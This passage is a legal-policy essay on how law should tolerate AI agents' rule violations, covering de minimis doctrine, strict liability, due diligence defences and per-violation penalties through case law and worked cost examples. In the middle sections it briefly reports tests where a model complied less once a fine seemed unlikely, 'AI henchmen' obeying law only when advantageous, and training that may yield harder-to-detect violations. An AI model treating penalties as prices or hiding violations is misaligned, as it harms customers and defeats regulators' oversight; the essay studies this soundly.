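Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares legal change to evolution, with deviations from a rule as the mutations. Most do no good, but they give courts and lawmakers alternatives to choose from. For instance, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Custers worries that technology that makes violations impossible would hide the signs that a rule has become unfair, because fewer cases would reach a judge.

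Sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal in Minnesota until 2001, yet by 2013 the state had legalised same-sex marriage. Schneier argues in *The Value of Breaking the Law* that this change would have been much less likely if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s.

In theory, perfect enforcement could also speed up reform. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* raises the possibility that frustration with perfectly enforced bad laws could push lawmakers to adopt better ones. This is plausible for speed limits, which annoy most voters, but much less so for laws that burden a minority. Custers notes that under apartheid in South Africa, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules.

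Even if the law needs some disobedience, an agent's mistakes do little to meet that need. An email sent to the wrong customer is not an objection to marketing law, and nobody will reconsider the law because of it. A deviation helps only if someone notices it and asks whether the rule was right. Custers himself writes that strong enforcement is not a bad thing in itself.

A more important question is whether agents would stop people from challenging a rule. If every agent refused to act on a disputed reading of the law, an operator that relied on agents could not easily bring a test case. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that AI systems that never resisted the law could create new problems, but that letting them choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. One way to address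 both concerns is to leave the choice to people. An operator could openly instruct its agent to follow a reasonable but contested reading and defend that reading in court.

### Why machines might deserve less leeway

Becker's theory allows for some crime partly because a government can only discourage people from offending. A developer, however, can change the AI agent itself. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that because people design AI agents, they should be able to make them refuse certain violations from the start. Developers also have to rely more on design because, according to Lawfare, an agent has no prison sentence or disgrace to fear. On this view, a developer that knows how to prevent a violation but leaves the agent unchanged cannot excuse the violation as ordinary human error.

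The tests of rule-breaking partly support this view. Some models broke rules far more often than others on identical tasks, so developers' choices matter. But a redesign that works for a simple rule may not work for one that requires judgement. A filter can block every email to a listed address, but no filter can reliably decide whether an advertisement is misleading. According to Lawfare, even making agents reliably do what their principals intend is an unsolved problem.

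The ability to redesign agents still affects the standard they should meet. Lin argues that it may be right to give machines a stricter driving test than people, because examiners can presume that a human driver will show judgement in situations the test doesn't cover. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Lawfare discusses, proposes treating an AI system's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all people and machines doing the same thing.

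If applied to rule violations, this standard would automatically become stricter as agents took over the work. Suppose that clerks break a rule 10 times in 100,000 actions and most agents break it once. If clerks and agents each perform half the actions, the average is 5.5, and an agent that breaks the rule 3 times meets the standard. Once agents perform 99% of the actions, the average falls to about 1.1, and the same agent fails. People's performance affects the standard less and less, but an agent would need a perfect record only if everyone else had one.

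### Allowances that operators can spend

A published allowance may encourage violations that would not otherwise happen. Suppose a regulator announces that it will impose no penalty for up to 20 violations a year. The retailer in the table was paying for three rounds of checks and committing ten violations, because the penalties made that its cheapest choice. It can now drop the third round and save $800 while staying within the allowance, but its customers suffer another $1,000 of harm.

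An agent might also use up an allowance for violations. O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when doing so is advantageous, would have every reason to. In the purchasing tests, Gemini 3 Flash complied far less often once its prompt mentioned an unlikely audit and a modest fine, so a model can treat a penalty as a price. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that developers who train for good scores on compliance tests may inadvertently produce systems that break the law in ways that are harder to detect.

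Whether operators would use up an allowance depends on how regulators design it. Drivers would find it hard to exploit the grace period on a red-light camera because they can't plan their arrival to within a fifth of a second, but the retailer could easily exploit an allowance of 20 emails by counting them. Regulators could limit the harm by using the threshold only to decide when to investigate or impose a penalty. Even below the threshold, the retailer would still have to compensate each victim and correct every cause it discovered.

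### Small wrongs and the people who suffer them

The cost table adds up everyone's gains and losses, although different people receive them. The retailer saves money by stopping at ten violations, while the harm falls on ten customers who never agreed to this. People accept small impositions such as noise and traffic partly because they impose similar burdens in return, but customers have no such arrangement with a retailer's agent. The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same people, for example if the agent keeps failing to match unusual names to its unsubscribe list.

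Compensation answers much of this objection when the harm is financial and the retailer can find the victims. It works less well for lost privacy or for people who never learn what happened. Compensation should also reflect a real loss, because a fixed payment for every trivial breach can attract people who go looking for breaches, as the Google Fonts demands show.

Human offenders cannot escape liability by showing that they rarely break the law. A driver who stops at a thousand red lights and runs one has still committed an offence. It would be strange to allow an operator of AI agents a defence that the law denies to the operator's human employees.

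But a good record can affect what happens after a violation. Custers notes that prosecutors in countries including France, Germany and the Netherlands may choose not to prosecute an offence. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* observes that the law can excuse, justify or forgive minor infractions. A justified act was right in the circumstances, as when someone breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. An excuse means that the person was not to blame. Forgiveness leaves the act wrong and the person responsible, but lightens or waives the punishment. A low violation rate can support only forgiveness, because it doesn't show whether any particular violation was right or unavoidable.

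### Which rules leave room for tolerance

The permitted violation rate should be lowest for clear rules that software can check. Honouring an unsubscribe list, for example, takes no legal judgement, and a filter costs about the same for a million emails as for a thousand. The permitted rate should therefore be close to zero, with a small margin for faults such as a delayed update to the list.

Tolerating some violations is easiest to defend when a rule requires judgement and breaking it does small, repairable harm. An agent that writes product descriptions will sometimes misjudge what counts as misleading, and an agent that never risked this would write almost nothing. The cost of prevention and the loss of lawful work both justify permitting some rate of violations, provided the rate falls as the technology improves and customers can recover what they lose.

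The economic argument itself favours extreme caution about grave wrongs such as fraud or violence, because a single violation does more harm than a great many unnecessary refusals. No developer can guarantee that an agent will never commit such a wrong, but regulators need not announce an acceptable number. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* distinguishes formal guarantees of compliance from specifications that state only a probability of compliance. Guarantees suit actions that software can block outright, such as payments above a fixed limit, while probabilities suit decisions that depend on judgement.

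Outdated and rarely enforced rules are the hardest to classify. Lax enforcement is a reason for lawmakers to review these rules before agents start applying them millions of times a day. It is a much weaker reason for an operator to ignore them in the meantime, since the operator would be deciding for itself which laws are still binding.

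## When the law treats a violation as too small to matter

Courts and regulators already let some breaches pass as too trivial for the law to act on, so operators need not decide for themselves which ones matter. This principle is called de minimis, from the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

Most of an AI agent's violations would look trivial individually, so an operator has an obvious reason to invoke the principle. But an agent can repeat the same minor violation a million times. Courts have faced this problem on a smaller scale, mostly in disputes over a few unpaid minutes of work.

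### Trivial, excused, unprosecuted or lawful

A de minimis breach is still a breach, unlike conduct that the rule does not cover. For example, the CAN-SPAM Act lets people stop a company's marketing emails but not its order confirmations. A retailer's agent therefore commits no violation when it sends order confirmations to customers who have unsubscribed from offers, no matter how many it sends.

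An excuse depends on whether the violator is to blame, while de minimis depends mainly on how small the violation is. Suppose a contractor gives the retailer a corrupted unsubscribe list and the agent emails 50,000 people who had opted out. A court might excuse the retailer if the retailer had no way of knowing about the error, but nobody would call the breach trivial. A shop assistant who knowingly takes home one of the company's pencils has no excuse, yet a court might find the theft too trivial for a conviction.

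Officials may also decline to pursue a breach that nobody has found trivial, because they lack staff or have more urgent cases, and they can decide differently about the next offender. The de minimis principle, by contrast, usually requires a judgement about the breach itself. Under the Maine Legislature's *De minimis infractions*, for example, a judge may dismiss a criminal case after examining the conduct and giving the prosecutor a chance to be heard.

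A regulator can choose not to cite a late report, and the same report can also count as a minor violation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (2026) told staff not to cite certain violations of the rules on reporting non-emergency events. This enforcement policy lasted until 23 November 2026 at the latest. The memorandum also noted that late reports could count as minor violations, which inspectors need not document anyway.

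An auditor of the retailer's agent should leave lawful order confirmations out of the violation count but include breaches that are trivial, excused or unprosecuted, preferably under separate headings. If unprosecuted breaches were left out, the agent's measured violation rate would fall whenever a regulator had too few staff to pursue them.

### How courts and regulators recognise a trifle

The American Law Institute drafted the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, and section 2.12 deals with trivial offences. Hawaii's legislature enacted a version in 1972 that allows a court to dismiss a prosecution if the defendant's conduct was customarily tolerated, or if it did too little of the harm the law aims to prevent "to warrant the condemnation of conviction". A court may also dismiss a case with other extenuating features that the legislature cannot have had in mind,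 but it must then give its reasons in writing.

In Maine's version, a customary tolerance does not count if the person whose interest was at stake expressly refused it. By that reasoning, an agent could not rely on custom to justify scraping a website whose terms forbid it, even if many other visitors do the same.

A small quantity does not guarantee a dismissal either. *State v. Zarrilli*, a New Jersey decision, describes an earlier case in which the state charged a prisoner with possessing 0.65 grams of cocaine. The court held that this was not trivial, especially in a prison, where security concerns made it more serious. The setting could matter just as much for an agent. Sending an appointment reminder a day late may be a serious lapse at a hospital even if it would be trivial at a hairdresser's.

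Safety regulators use narrower tests. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cites even a less serious violation of workplace-safety standards only if the violation has "a direct and immediate relationship" to workers' safety and health, according to its *Field Operations Manual*. Departures without that relationship are de minimis, and OSHA's governing statute allows it to issue a notice instead of a citation. Ladder rungs an inch farther apart than a standard permits might qualify, provided that workers can climb them just as safely.

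The NRC defines a minor violation at a nuclear site as one less significant than Severity Level IV, the lowest grade on its scale. Minor violations do not warrant enforcement action, and inspectors do not normally write them up, but the company must still correct them. Requiring correction without punishment also suits AI agents well.

Leaving minor violations unrecorded works less well for agents, because nobody can then add them up. The NRC partly makes up for this by letting inspectors list the company's own corrective-action documents among the papers they reviewed. Software can easily log an agent's known violations, so a regulator of agents would have less reason to leave them unrecorded.

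The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets numeric defect levels for food because it would be impractical to grow and process food without any harmless natural defects. The FDA may treat chocolate as adulterated if six 100-gram samples contain an average of 60 or more insect fragments, or if any one sample contains 90 or more. For peanut butter, the level is an average of 30 fragments per 100 grams.

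FDA rules require manufacturers to reduce defects to the lowest level currently feasible, even if their products already fall within the agency's defect levels. The rules also forbid them to blend a lot that exceeds a defect level with a cleaner one to bring the average down. A similar ban for agents would stop an operator from lowering its violation rate by adding harmless price comparisons to the total.

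### When small breaches add up

The U.S. Supreme Court judged several small activities together in *Wisconsin Department of Revenue v. William Wrigley, Jr., Co.* (1992). Federal law barred a state from taxing the income of a company that only solicited orders there. Wrigley, a Chicago chewing-gum maker, claimed this immunity in Wisconsin, although its salespeople also replaced shops' stale gum and occasionally sold the shops gum from their cars.

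The justices first decided which activities the immunity covered. Recruiting and training salespeople counted as part of soliciting orders, so Wrigley did not need to show that these activities were trivial. Replacing stale gum did not count, because the company would have wanted to do it even without a sales force. The dissenting justices would have treated replacing the gum as an ordinary courtesy that was part of soliciting.

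Wrigley replied that the activities outside the immunity were de minimis. It pointed out that the gum sold from salespeople's cars made up only 0.00007% of its annual sales in Wisconsin, or several hundred dollars a year. The majority held that, taken together, the activities "clearly are not" de minimis, so it did not decide whether any one of them was trivial on its own. Salespeople continually exchanged stale gum as a matter of company policy, and Wrigley kept several thousand dollars' worth of gum in the state. The immunity depended on the company's connection with Wisconsin, and these activities added meaningfully to it.

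Wrigley therefore could not excuse its conduct by pointing to the size of its other business. An operator would be making much the same argument if it defended a million violations by pointing to 100 billion actions. The comparison correctly gives a violation rate of one in 100,000, but it does not show whether the violations did much harm.

Disputes over wages have produced a more detailed test. In 1946 the Supreme Court said that employers could disregard "a few seconds or minutes" of work outside scheduled hours. The Ninth Circuit's *Lindow v. United States* (1984) then listed three factors that many federal courts have adopted:

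- how hard it would be in practice to record the extra time
- how much time it adds up to
- how regularly the employee does the work

The workers in *Lindow* operated hydroelectric dams for the Army Corps of Engineers. They usually arrived about 15 minutes before their shifts and spent an average of seven or eight minutes reading the log book and talking to the outgoing crew. At seven and a half minutes a shift, this would come to about 31 hours over a year of 250 shifts. The judges explained that such totals matter because it would be unfair to pay one worker $50 for one week's work but deny the same sum to another who had earned $1 a week for 50 weeks.

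Yet the dam workers lost. The judges accepted that their total claim might be substantial, but found the work irregular and hard to record. Workers sometimes drank coffee and chatted before their shifts, and sometimes left the log book until later. A large total therefore weighs against the de minimis defence under *Lindow* but does not automatically defeat it. The workers also sought pay for opening security gates, which took up to three minutes. The judges rejected that claim because federal law excludes time spent travelling to the place of work, so they did not have to decide whether three minutes was trivial.

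The California Supreme Court's *Troester v. Starbucks Corporation* (2018) reached the opposite result under state law. Douglas Troester, a shift supervisor, had to clock out before he sent the day's sales data to headquarters, set the alarm, locked the door and walked his colleagues to their cars. These tasks took him four to ten minutes a day and added up to 12 hours and 50 minutes over 17 months, worth $102.67 at the minimum wage of $8 an hour. The court noted that this was enough to pay a utility bill or buy a week's groceries.

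The judges held that an employer could not use the de minimis defence to avoid paying for minutes of work that it regularly required. California law requires payment for all hours worked, and it protects periods as short as a ten-minute rest break. The judges also doubted that the worker alone should bear the burden of poor records. Employers can track time with phones and other devices, estimate it, or rearrange the work, as Starbucks apparently did eventually.

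*Troester* left the defence available for work that is very brief or irregular. In separate opinions, Justice Kruger suggested cases where it might still apply, such as a rare software glitch that delays an employee's login by two or three minutes, and Justice Cuéllar warned against pushing employers to monitor every fraction of a second of their workers' lives. Justice Cuéllar's concern is weaker for AI agents because they can log their own actions without anyone watching a worker, although the logs may contain customers' private information.

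Federal courts still recognise the de minimis defence, but better technology makes it harder to use. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cadena v. Customer Connexx LLC* (2024), call-centre workers sought pay for time spent starting and shutting down their computers, since they could clock in only after a computer was running. Their estimates ranged from a few seconds to 30 minutes a shift. The judges sent the case back because the employer had not established that the time was trivial. The work recurred every shift, though its length varied, and the employer could have put a time clock on the wall.

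The wage decisions mainly add up each worker's losses, so they help less when an agent does a tiny harm once to each of a million people. *Troester* comes closest to addressing this situation, because the judges gave class actions, which combine many people's small claims into one lawsuit, as a further reason to doubt the defence. They cited an earlier case about a surcharge of four cents a gallon on petrol bought with credit cards, which few customers would have sued over alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that class actions are essential to AI policy because AI spreads harm at the same scale as it automates work.

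Legislators and judges still lack a developed theory of how scale changes a wrong. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) finds that they usually treat scale intuitively and mean little more by it than a larger amount of something. A million late emails differ from one in more than quantity. They may have a single cause and a single remedy, and they may enrich the sender.

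### Why trivial breaches can have a serious total

An operator might argue that a million trivial breaches are trivial in total, and sometimes this is reasonable. If an agent makes a million people wait one extra second each, the delays add up to about 278 hours. That total makes the delay sound worse than it was for any of them, because no one lost a noticeable amount of time.

The argument fails when the harms accumulate in one place, as when automated visits overload a website. It also fails when the operator collects the gains. Customers may not notice an overcharge of ten cents, but a retailer that overcharges a million of them by that much gains $100,000.

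The cost of putting things right can change as well. One reason for the de minimis principle is that a lawsuit may cost more than the harm it would remedy. Let h be the average harm of a breach and k the cost of dealing with one breach separately. If cost is the only concern, pursuing a single breach makes no sense when h is less than k. Now suppose that N breaches have the same cause, that one investigation costing F can find it, and that compensating each victim adds an administrative cost of c. Pursuing all the breaches together is worthwhile when

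N × h > F + N × c

Dividing both sides by N gives

h > F/N + c

The cost of an investigation per breach shrinks towards zero as the number of breaches grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each breach does ten cents of harm, the investigation costs $50,000, and each compensation payment costs two cents to arrange. Remedying a single breach would cost far more than the harm it did. But a million breaches do $100,000 of harm and cost $70,000 to deal with. The break-even point is 625,000 breaches, and it would be lower if the investigation also prevented future breaches.

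Investigating breaches together helps only if they have something in common. If each of a million breaches needs its own $5 inquiry, remedying $100,000 of total harm would cost $5 million. The formula therefore gives a reason to treat breaches caused by one repeated fault more strictly than the same number of unrelated breaches, even if the total harm is the same.

Some rules leave little room for the defence, even for a single violation. In *Cadena*, the Ninth Circuit discussed *Sandifer v. U.S. Steel* (2014), a Supreme Court case about the time steelworkers spent putting on protective gear. The provision at issue was "all about trifles", so the justices saw no sense in ignoring the minute a worker took to put on glasses while counting the minute for a hood. Marketing law raises the same difficulty, because almost every unwanted email is a trifle, and the right to unsubscribe would be worth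 very little if trifles were exempt. Amazon's requirement that an agent identify itself in every request is also a small matter each time, but it is useful to Amazon only if agents obey it consistently.

### Three agent cases

Suppose a law requires the retailer to notify subscribers at least seven days before it renews a subscription and charges them $20. The retailer's agent sends one customer the notice a day late. The customer still has six days to cancel, but about one customer in 200 would cancel in time with seven days' notice and not with six, so the average loss is ten cents. The agent has broken the rule, but an isolated lapse like this would be trivial under most of the tests above. The retailer should still accept a late cancellation if the customer asks for one.

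In a second case, a scheduling fault makes the agent send the same notice a day late to a million customers. About 5,000 of them each pay $20 they would otherwise have avoided, a total of $100,000, and the other 995,000 lose nothing. The average loss is ten cents, but no customer loses that amount. The retailer can find every late notice in its logs and fix the fault with a single repair, and it keeps the money until it pays refunds. All three *Lindow* factors would count against the retailer because the total is substantial, the pattern is steady and the records are good.

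However, a court that applied those factors customer by customer might not see that the breach recurred, because each customer received only one late notice. *Wrigley* is a better model because the justices looked at everything the company had done in the state.

The third case involves a million unrelated slips. One customer gets a late renewal notice, another gets a receipt with the wrong tax number, and a supplier gets a form without a required reference. In the table, the assumed harm from these slips also averages ten cents each.

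| | One late notice | One fault, a million late notices | A million unrelated slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm per breach | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Expected total harm | 10 cents | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pattern | Isolated | The same breach each time | Different breaches, steady overall number |
| Prevention | Little to gain from a special check | One repair | Many separate repairs |
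| De minimis defence | Strong | Weak | Strong for each slip, doubtful for the total |

The unrelated slips resemble Justice Kruger's occasional software glitches, and prosecuting them one by one would achieve little. But the operator could have predicted their total from the violation rate before putting the agent to work. In *Cadena*, the time lost each day was unpredictable, but the judges still regarded the work as regular because some of it occurred every shift. An operator whose agent commits thousands of assorted slips every day is in a similar position.

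The operator would also need to show that the slips are unrelated. A late notice, an expired discount and a misdated invoice may look like three different errors even though the agent made all of them by mishandling time zones. The operator holds the logs and can test for a common cause much more easily than its customers. Federal courts place the burden of proving triviality on the employer in wage cases, and it would make sense to place it on the operator here. If the slips prove to be unrelated, a regulator would do better to set a permitted rate for them than to declare each one too small to matter.

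### What a rule for agents would have to specify

A de minimis rule for agents would need to limit the harm a single act could do. The limit should apply to the worst loss a customer could reasonably suffer, since a customer could lose $20 even if the average loss is ten cents. It should also vary with the setting, as the New Jersey prison case suggests.

The rule would need a separate limit on total harm that specifies the period it covers and the agents whose acts count. If each agent had its own limit, an operator could avoid the rule by dividing the work among a hundred copies of one agent. All of an operator's agents should therefore share one limit.

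A third limit should cap the number of violations against any one victim. Sending five late notices to one customer can do more damage than sending one each to five customers. The FDA's standard for chocolate similarly sets one limit for the average of six samples and another for any single sample.

Breaches that recur regularly from the same cause should be limited in number. US tax law has a precedent in its rules on small employee benefits. The 2002 edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* limits both the value and the frequency of certain benefits, and an employer that exceeds either limit loses the exemption for the whole benefit, not just the excess. A similar rule for agents would give operators a strong reason to look for common causes early, but it would be harsh on a careful operator that exceeded a limit by a single breach.

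The exception should be even narrower when violations are easy to prevent. If the retailer could stop late notices by correcting one setting, it should not be able to excuse them as minor once it learns of the fault. Finally, the rule should require every known breach to be corrected, as the NRC does, and recorded, which the NRC does not always require of its inspectors.

With invented figures, such a rule might exempt a breach from penalties if all of these conditions held:

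- no one could reasonably lose more than $25 from it
- the operator's agents had done less than $10,000 of such harm that year
- no customer had suffered more than two such breaches that year
- no single cause had produced more than 100 of them
- the operator had no simple means of prevention that it knew about and failed to use
- the operator recorded the breach, compensated any loss and repaired the cause within 30 days

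The single late notice would qualify for the exemption. The scheduling fault would lose the exemption at the 101st notice, long before it reached a million customers. The unrelated slips would qualify until their total harm reached $10,000, which would take 100,000 slips at ten cents each.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a graduated response that could avoid such sharp cut-offs. Once someone had verified an agent's breach, each party that deals with the agent would restrict its standing in proportion to the breach, and restore it after a remedy. A late notice might lead to a slight restriction instead of a full penalty or none. But the parties would still have to decide what the response should be proportionate to. If each of the million customers considered only their own ten-cent breach, they might all respond mildly to a fault that cost $100,000.

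## Liability without fault, and the defences that soften it

An operator whose agent has sent a million late notices cannot call the breach trivial, but it may argue that it took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability that argument fails, because the operator is liable whether or not it was at fault. Legislators have long used strict liability in rules about food, pollution and traffic. Judges and legislators have also softened it with defences for those who took care, and those defences show what an operator of AI agents might have to do to earn leniency.

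### Two company presidents

The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts, although nobody had shown that he knew of the shipments. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought the statute applied only to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

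Justice Frankfurter explained for the majority that this kind of law "dispenses with the conventional requirement for criminal conduct", namely awareness of wrongdoing. He reasoned that someone has to bear the risk of a bad drug, and that Congress had put it on those who share responsibility for the shipment because distributors can at least find out what they are selling, while the public is helpless. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that judges should not impute it to someone who knew nothing unless Congress had clearly told them to.

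The statute exempted a seller from the penalties if it had received the goods in good faith and held a signed guaranty from its supplier that the goods complied with the law. An operator could ask its agent's developer for a similar guaranty, though a developer whose models break rules in tests would be unwise to give one.

The second president, John Park, ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA warned him about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. In 1971 its inspectors found rodents at another in Baltimore. Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that a divisional vice president was already investigating. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still held some rodent-contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park did not, but a jury convicted him and the judge fined him $50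 on each of five counts.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The justices held that executives with authority over food safety must seek out violations and, above all, take measures to prevent them. This duty demands great vigilance but not what is "objectively impossible". If an executive produces evidence of having been powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive could have prevented it.

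Park was partly to blame. He knew that sanitation had failed in Philadelphia. Largely the same people were responsible for it in Baltimore, and he admitted at trial that the system "wasn't working perfectly". Under a similar statute, an operator's executives would be in his position if they learned that their agent was ignoring unsubscribe requests in one country, fixed the problem there, and never checked the other countries.

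### Does strict liability punish the careful?

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) sets out the debate over whether regulatory offences should require fault. Supporters of strict liability argue that people take more care when they know no excuse will help them. They add that having to prove each defendant's state of mind in petty cases would overwhelm the courts, and that the penalties are slight and carry little stigma.

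The Canadian judges found the opposing arguments stronger. If no amount of care counts as a defence, someone who already takes every reasonable precaution may see no point in taking more. Nobody had produced evidence that strict liability raised standards. A convicted defendant loses time, pays legal fees and suffers damage to their reputation. Fines that were once $20 or $25 could now reach thousands of dollars. Since judges already heard evidence of a defendant's care at sentencing, they might as well hear it when deciding guilt.

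Scale strengthens the objection, because even an agent far more careful than a clerk is almost certain to commit some violation in a year. If every violation were a strict liability offence, practically every operator of a busy agent would be an offender every year. A conviction would no longer distinguish careful operators from careless ones, and the penalty would become a running cost. In *Dotterweich* the justices quoted a congressional committee's complaint that some manufacturers saw the old penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business".

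Economists have a good reply, at least where the operator pays compensation rather than a fine. In 1980 Steven Shavell pointed out that strict liability affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. In the earlier cost table, the retailer did best with three rounds of checks, which cost $2,400 a year and left ten violations that did $1,000 of harm. Suppose reasonable care requires exactly those three rounds, and the agent earns the retailer $3,000 a year before these costs.

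| | Careful operators owe nothing | Operators always pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of checks | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Compensation | $0 | $1,000 |
| Retailer's gain or loss | $600 gain | $400 loss |

The retailer would run the same three rounds of checks under either rule, because a fourth costs more than the harm it prevents. But only strict liability would lead the retailer to give up the agent. That is the better outcome, because the checks and harm together cost $3,400 and the agent earns only $3,000.

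This argument justifies making careful operators pay for the harm they cause. It is a much weaker reason to convict them, because an operator can compensate a customer without being accused of wrongdoing. Insurance may also weaken the incentive. Lawfare reports that some scholars doubt insurers will make operators safer, because cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. An insurer that could not measure an agent's violation rate would charge careful and careless operators the same premium.

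### The due diligence defence

The city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a contractor, Cherokee Disposal, to get rid of its rubbish. Cherokee buried freshwater springs and piled waste over them, to within twenty feet of a creek. The creek became polluted, and prosecutors charged both the city and the contractor. Four lower courts heard the case and disagreed about whether the city's state of mind mattered.

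The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle course by dividing offences into three classes, which differ in what the prosecution must prove and in whether a careful defendant can avoid conviction.

| Class | What the prosecution must prove | Is reasonable care a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Full criminal offences | The act, plus intent, knowledge or recklessness | The defendant does not need it, since carelessness alone is not enough for guilt |
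| "Strict liability" offences | The act | Yes, if the defendant proves it |
| "Absolute liability" offences | The act | No |

Canadian lawyers use "absolute liability" for what lawyers elsewhere usually call strict liability. Regulatory offences such as pollution fall into the middle class unless the legislature has made clear that care is no defence. An offence's class can determine the outcome of a case. In an Ontario speeding case, a driver had trusted a speedometer that turned out to be broken. One court set aside the conviction because the mistake was reasonable, but a higher court restored it because it considered speeding an absolute liability offence.

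For the middle class of offences, the prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant must then show that it probably took all reasonable care. The judges put this burden on the defendant because usually nobody else knows what precautions it took. The same reasoning suits AI agents, because their operators hold the logs, test results and instructions.

A company that relies on the defence must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make sure that the system works. A retailer that installed an unsubscribe filter but never checked it would meet only the first requirement. The defence depends on the care taken by the people who direct the company, not by the employee who committed the act. By analogy, an AI agent's mistake would not by itself defeat the defence, nor would the agent's apparent good intentions establish it.

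The judges also held that a city cannot shed its responsibility by hiring a contractor, since it can supervise the work through the contract or its by-laws. They thought a householder who pays for rubbish collection would probably not be liable if the collector dumped the rubbish in a river, but a large corporation that gave its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced local firm would probably be in an entirely different position. A shopper who uses a popular assistant to buy groceries resembles the householder, while a retailer that entrusts a million customers to a start-up's untested agent resembles the corporation.

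A large volume of work is no excuse for failing to inspect it. In an earlier Canadian case, a fish company had more than 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises, some of them smaller than the law allowed. The company pleaded that it did not know about the small ones. The judges rejected this because a responsible employee could easily have found out as the lobsters passed through the company's packing shed. In *Sault Ste. Marie*, the judges interpreted that decision as leaving a defence open to a company that had done everything possible to find out. Nobody can read all of an agent's million actions, but an operator that never examined a sample would be in much the same position as the fish company.

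The word "reasonable" is the defence's weak point. Research described in Lawfare found that jurors judging whether someone was careless give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. If few operators test their agents for rule-breaking, a jury might excuse an operator that does not. Regulators could avoid this by publishing minimum precautions before skipping them becomes the norm.

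### Honest errors in debt collection

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, passed in 1977, contains a similar defence with more specific conditions. To use it, a debt collector must prove that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a "bona fide" (genuine) error that happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

The last three words matter most, because they tie the procedures to the kind of error that occurred. Suppose a collector's agent sends a demand for payment to the wrong Maria Lopez. Comparing addresses and dates of birth before each message would be a procedure adapted to that error. A standing instruction to obey the law would be a poor substitute, since agents in the Aithos Foundation's tests still broke the law in most runs after receiving one. A collector also could not rely for long on a procedure it knew was failing. Once a check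 has confused people who share a name three times, it is no longer reasonably adapted to preventing that error.

The defence does not cover mistakes about what the Act means. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court refused it to a law firm that had told a homeowner to dispute a debt in writing, which a lower court had found the Act did not require. A collector whose agent interprets the law for itself could therefore use the defence if the agent confused two customers, but not if it misread the Act, however thoroughly the collector had tested the agent's legal reasoning.

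The defences in these cases would require different records from an operator.

| Defence | What the operator would have to show | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's guaranty (*Dotterweich*) | Good faith, and a supplier's signed promise that the product complies | The promise itself |
| Powerlessness (*Park*) | Some evidence that it could not have prevented or corrected the violation | Who could change or stop the agent, and when they learned of the fault |
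| Due diligence (*Sault Ste. Marie*) | A proper system of prevention, and reasonable steps to keep it working | Tests, monitoring results and repairs |
| Bona fide error (debt collection) | An unintended slip, despite procedures aimed at that kind of slip | A check for each foreseeable kind of error, and logs showing that it ran |

The defence of powerlessness would rarely help, because an operator can usually switch its agent off. Due diligence suits agents best, because it rewards precautions that reduce violations and can apply to errors that no specific procedure anticipated. The debt-collection defence is a useful supplement for errors that operators already know about.

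### When every violation has a price

A modest penalty can become enormous when the law applies it to each violation. ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products through a network of customers and promoters, tried to win back people who had left by phone. Staff placed the calls at first, but by 2015 an automated system could make tens of thousands with the push of a button. Many of the calls played recorded messages. Federal law requires prior consent for such calls, and a 2013 rule added that people must see a clear written disclosure before they consent. Some people had ticked a box on ViSalus's enrolment forms to receive promotions, but the forms had no such disclosure.

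The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets each recipient claim at least $500 per unlawful call. It makes no allowance for a low error rate, unlike the rule that lets telemarketers abandon a small percentage of their calls. A jury found that ViSalus had committed 1,850,440 violations, which came to $925,220,000 in damages at $500 each. Nearly two months later, the federal regulator retroactively excused the company from the disclosure rule, but this came too late because ViSalus had never raised consent as a defence.

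ViSalus called the award a "death sentence" and asked the trial judge, Michael Simon, to reduce it to less than a dollar per call. Simon refused, objecting that under the company's argument, a penalty that was valid for one violation would become invalid once the defendant had committed enough of them (Insurance Journal, 2020).

The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) but told Judge Simon to reconsider the total. It held that the constitutional guarantee of due process can limit a sum of penalties even when each one is valid. It relied on a 1919 Supreme Court decision that forbids awards "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense". It suggested weighing several factors, including the size of the total, how persistent the violations were, whether they were technical, and how culpable the defendant was. Fault therefore matters when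 judges assess the total, even though it was irrelevant to liability.

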